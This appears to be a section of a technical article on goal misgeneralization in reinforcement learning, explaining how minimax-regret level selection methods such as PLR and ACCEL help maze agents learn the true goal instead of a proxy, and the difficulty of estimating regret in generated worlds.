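Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

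### Average return and worst-case regret

Training never finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about what can happen when the policy it finds is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The first concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there. The reason is simple. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most

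$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon .$$

Standard training has the same weakness on Waterbirds, where the smallest group carries about 1% of the weight. The theorem shows only that such a policy satisfies the training objective. Whether training produces it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret, over all possible levels, is as low as possible. If the policy can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore in any mixture of them:

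$$\max_{\theta} G^R(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{deployment}}\big[G^R(\pi;\theta)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The proxy doesn't appear in this argument at all, so the guarantee covers every proxy, including ones that nobody has thought of.

For example, let $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. One agent always pursues the proxy and earns no reward in distinguishing levels. Another pursues the true goal but fails at random in 0.5% of its attempts in every level.

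| Agent | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Highest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the proxy | 0.999 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Pursues the goal, a little clumsily | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Both agents are within 0.01 of the best average return in training, and the one with the wrong goal scores higher. But its worst-case regret is a hundred times the tolerance. Average return alone would rule it out only if more than 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, which is over ten times the actual share.

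The guarantee is weaker if the search for the worst level is imperfect, but only by as much as the search falls short. Partial observation is a bigger problem. Suppose a kettle is in one of two identical cupboards. The best possible return in each level belongs to a policy that happens to open the right cupboard first, so an agent that can't see inside will always have some regret on average. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that selection can get stuck on levels like these, where regret can't fall any further, while the agent stops improving on other levels. With their refined method, the agent continues to learn. This problem matters for generated worlds because an agent in a generated kitchen, for example, would usually see only what is in front of it.

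### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of randomly generated 13-by-13 mazes:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the example above.
- **Cheese on a Dish** gives a reward for reaching the cheese, which is on a dish in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels the two are in different places, and reaching either one ends the episode.
- **Keys and Chests** gives a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

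They compared three training methods. Domain randomization trains the agent on new levels drawn from the fixed training mix. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret in a buffer of 4,096 levels. It trains the agent only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL does the same but also adds altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits could make changes such as moving walls, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

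The researchers ran PLR and ACCEL with exact regret, which a program calculated from the map, and with estimated regret. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Fails until the share is about 10% | All hold at 1%, some at lower shares |
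| Cheese on a Dish | Holds from about 1% | Most hold at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Fails until the share is about 10% | ACCEL holds at far lower shares with exact regret, but does worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

The failures were goal misgeneralization. The agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. The 10% thresholds are well above the 2% that was enough in CoinRun.

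ACCEL with exact regret still worked in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, the lowest being 0.001%. From the reported settings, a training run on one of the cheese mazes would draw about 1.6 million new levels. About 156,000 of them would be distinguishing at a share of 10%, but only about 16 at 0.001%. ACCEL can work with so few because it makes many similar copies of any high-regret level it finds.

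Longer training is a less effective substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped failing at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't make it as reliable as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The result for the dish also depends on how prominent the dish is in the agent's input. The input had six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the proxy more attractive. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. Extra copies made domain randomization much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods, as one would hope from methods that don't rely on the intended feature being easy to learn.

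Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret fails badly because an impossible level always has a low return. Wrong labels ruin Just Train Twice for much the same reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing levels this way in Cheese in the Corner. In most runs, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels in the buffer, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents didn't even learn to solve ordinary levels. Exact regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no agent could have done better.

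### When the best return is unknown

Calculating exact regret requires solving the level. For the cheese mazes, a program finds the shortest path, and for Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders of collection. A generated kitchen has no map to run such a program on, so the best return has to be estimated.

The estimate in the maze experiments subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level:

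$$\hat G(\pi;\theta) = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and reaching it is worth about 0.98, but the agent always goes to the corner. Its true regret is about 0.98. If it has never found the cheese in this level, both terms are zero and so is the estimate, as it would be for an impossible level. If the agent has reached the cheese once by accident, the estimate rises to nearly 0.98. The method therefore depends on the agent reaching the goal by accident, which is fairly likely in a small maze with one piece of cheese. It is much less likely in Keys and Chests, where a high return in a distinguishing level requires quickly finding several of only three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is why ACCEL did badly there. ACCEL did even worse than PLR, apparently because its edits let it follow the misleading estimates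 further.

Other estimates use the critic, including two common ones introduced in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). Maximum Monte Carlo averages the gap between the highest return so far on a level and the critic's predictions during the episode. Positive value loss counts only the steps where the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so it would give a low score to a level where the agent expects a reward in the corner and doesn't get one.

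*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. Neither reliably picked out levels that the agent could solve sometimes but not always, and Maximum Monte Carlo slightly favored levels the agent already solved often. Exact regret worked well in the same task, so the problem was the estimates rather than the use of regret to choose levels.

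They propose instead choosing levels by learnability, which is $p(1-p)$ for an agent that succeeds with probability $p$. Learnability works well for finding levels of medium difficulty, but is less suitable for finding proxies. An agent that reaches the goal by accident in 2% of its attempts has a regret of about 0.98 but a learnability of about 0.02, where the maximum is 0.25. If it never reaches the goal, learnability is zero.

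An estimate from Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, looks for disappointments. If the environment is deterministic and the critic's values $V$ are right, the best possible return is at least what the agent could have expected at the most promising point of its episode, so

$$G \;\ge\; \max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big] - V(s_0),$$

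where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $r_k$ the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Their full method combines versions of this comparison over different numbers of steps, using the rewards that the agent actually received. In mazes where the agent sometimes needed a key to get through a door, PLR did very poorly with the two older estimates and much better with this one.

This should work for the CoinRun agent. Its critic predicted a reward at the wall, so levels with the coin elsewhere would get a high score. That score would be right only by luck, because the critic's prediction was wrong. But the method sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to avoid impossible levels. The CoinRun agent often ran into the coin by accident, but if an agent never did, the search would discard the levels where it fails worst.

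Estimates can also be too high. If a lever gives a reward of 1 on a random 10% of attempts whatever the agent does, the true regret is zero, but subtracting the average return (0.1) from the highest (1) gives an estimate of 0.9. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that selection can overemphasize tasks where the agent fails by chance. *PROWL* (2026) describes a similar problem with a learned world model, where an agent searched for situations that the model predicted badly. In one version, the score stayed high because the agent had learned to thrash the camera around, which caused large prediction errors but taught the model nothing useful.

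### What the generator and the reward have to provide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the two conditions that the maze results depend on. The agent must be able to train in distinguishing levels once the method has found them, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

When the training mix had no distinguishing levels, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had none to select. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese to a random position still prevented the failure. That edit wasn't specific to the corner, but it was possible only because the maze program stores the cheese's position as a separate setting. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit chose at random whether keys or chests would be scarce, and designing it is much closer to knowing in advance what separates the goal from its proxy.

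In a generated kitchen, the equivalent might be changing the prompt or the first frame, for example to put the kettle on a shelf. A program could try many such changes and keep the ones that raise the agent's regret. Mead and colleagues suggest using a regret estimate to guide a world model such as Genie while it generates what the agent sees. Neither approach will help if the model puts a stove next to the kettle whatever the instructions.

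The closest experiment so far is by Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, who ran prioritized level replay inside a learned world model. They trained the model on a million recorded steps from each of seven games, including CoinRun. Agents trained on selected levels scored 6.20 on new CoinRun levels, compared with 5.36 for agents trained in the same world model without selection. The experiment didn't test for goal misgeneralization, and three features of the method would make it a poor tool for that purpose:

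- Each "level" is a recorded starting frame with an episode length, so the method can choose between recorded situations but can't move the coin.
- Its score counts only outcomes that are better than the critic predicted. Reaching the wall and finding no coin adds nothing.
- A network trained on the same recordings predicts the reward. If the coin was always by the wall in those recordings, the network may reward the agent for reaching the wall.

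The third problem violates the condition that the reward is correct. If a judge accepts arrival at the stove as success, an agent that goes there has no measurable regret, and the method won't select the level. Random errors can instead give impossible levels high estimated regret. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success in 5% of failed episodes, and the agent attempts an impossible level 20 times. The chance of at least one false success is 64%, and a single one raises the highest recorded return to 1 and the estimated regret to about 0.95. Even a fairly accurate judge could therefore fill the buffer with impossible levels that exact regret would exclude.

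### Reading the selected levels

A regret-based method can correct an agent without anyone learning what was wrong with it. In the maze experiments, the training program output an agent that went to the cheese, with no description involving a corner or a dish. That is an advantage if the only aim is a better agent, but someone who wants to know whether other agents trained in the same worlds have the same problem needs a description of the correlation.

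The selected levels are a good place to look for one. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of ordinary levels and 30% of those in the buffer. A sample of 100 ordinary levels would most likely contain none of these, while 100 from the buffer would contain about 30. For mazes, a program can compare every setting between the two samples. For generated worlds, we could compare the opening frames, using the methods that describe how a classifier's mistakes differ from its correct answers. It would be best to save copies of the buffer throughout training, because levels drop out as the agent learns to handle them.

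High regret alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, since a long or confusing maze can also produce it. To see what an agent had learned, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 possible positions, and mapped the agent's return for each one. Agents trained with more advanced methods, or on more levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, succeeded at more positions, though some still failed in parts of the maze. ACCEL's edits may contribute to these failures, because in the main experiments they never moved the cheese. Such a map makes it easy to recognize when an agent is using location as a proxy, but only if someone thinks to vary the location.

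Another way to check an interpretation is to build new cases that share the suspected cause. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) does this on a small scale for board games. The researchers found a high-regret Go position that the agent learned to handle, then tested the agent on another position with the same structure.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates the process for language-model agents that do office and programming tasks. A language model explains a failure and names the condition that seems to trigger it. The system then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change details such as the subject or the file format, and runs the same agent on them. If there are at least three new tasks, the system counts the error as a habit of the agent when the error recurs in two thirds or more of them, and as specific to the original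 task when it never recurs. The system then groups similar failures and describes what they share. It produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

These tasks had reliable automatic checks, which generated kitchens lack, and most failures were things like stopping before saving a file. Still, the procedure would suit a high-regret level well. If the explanation for a failure is "the agent goes to the stove instead of the kettle", the new levels would be different kitchens with the kettle away from the stove. Moving the kettle back beside the stove in each kitchen would test whether the kitchens themselves were too hard. If the agent then succeeds, they weren't, and the kettle's position is the likely cause of the failure.
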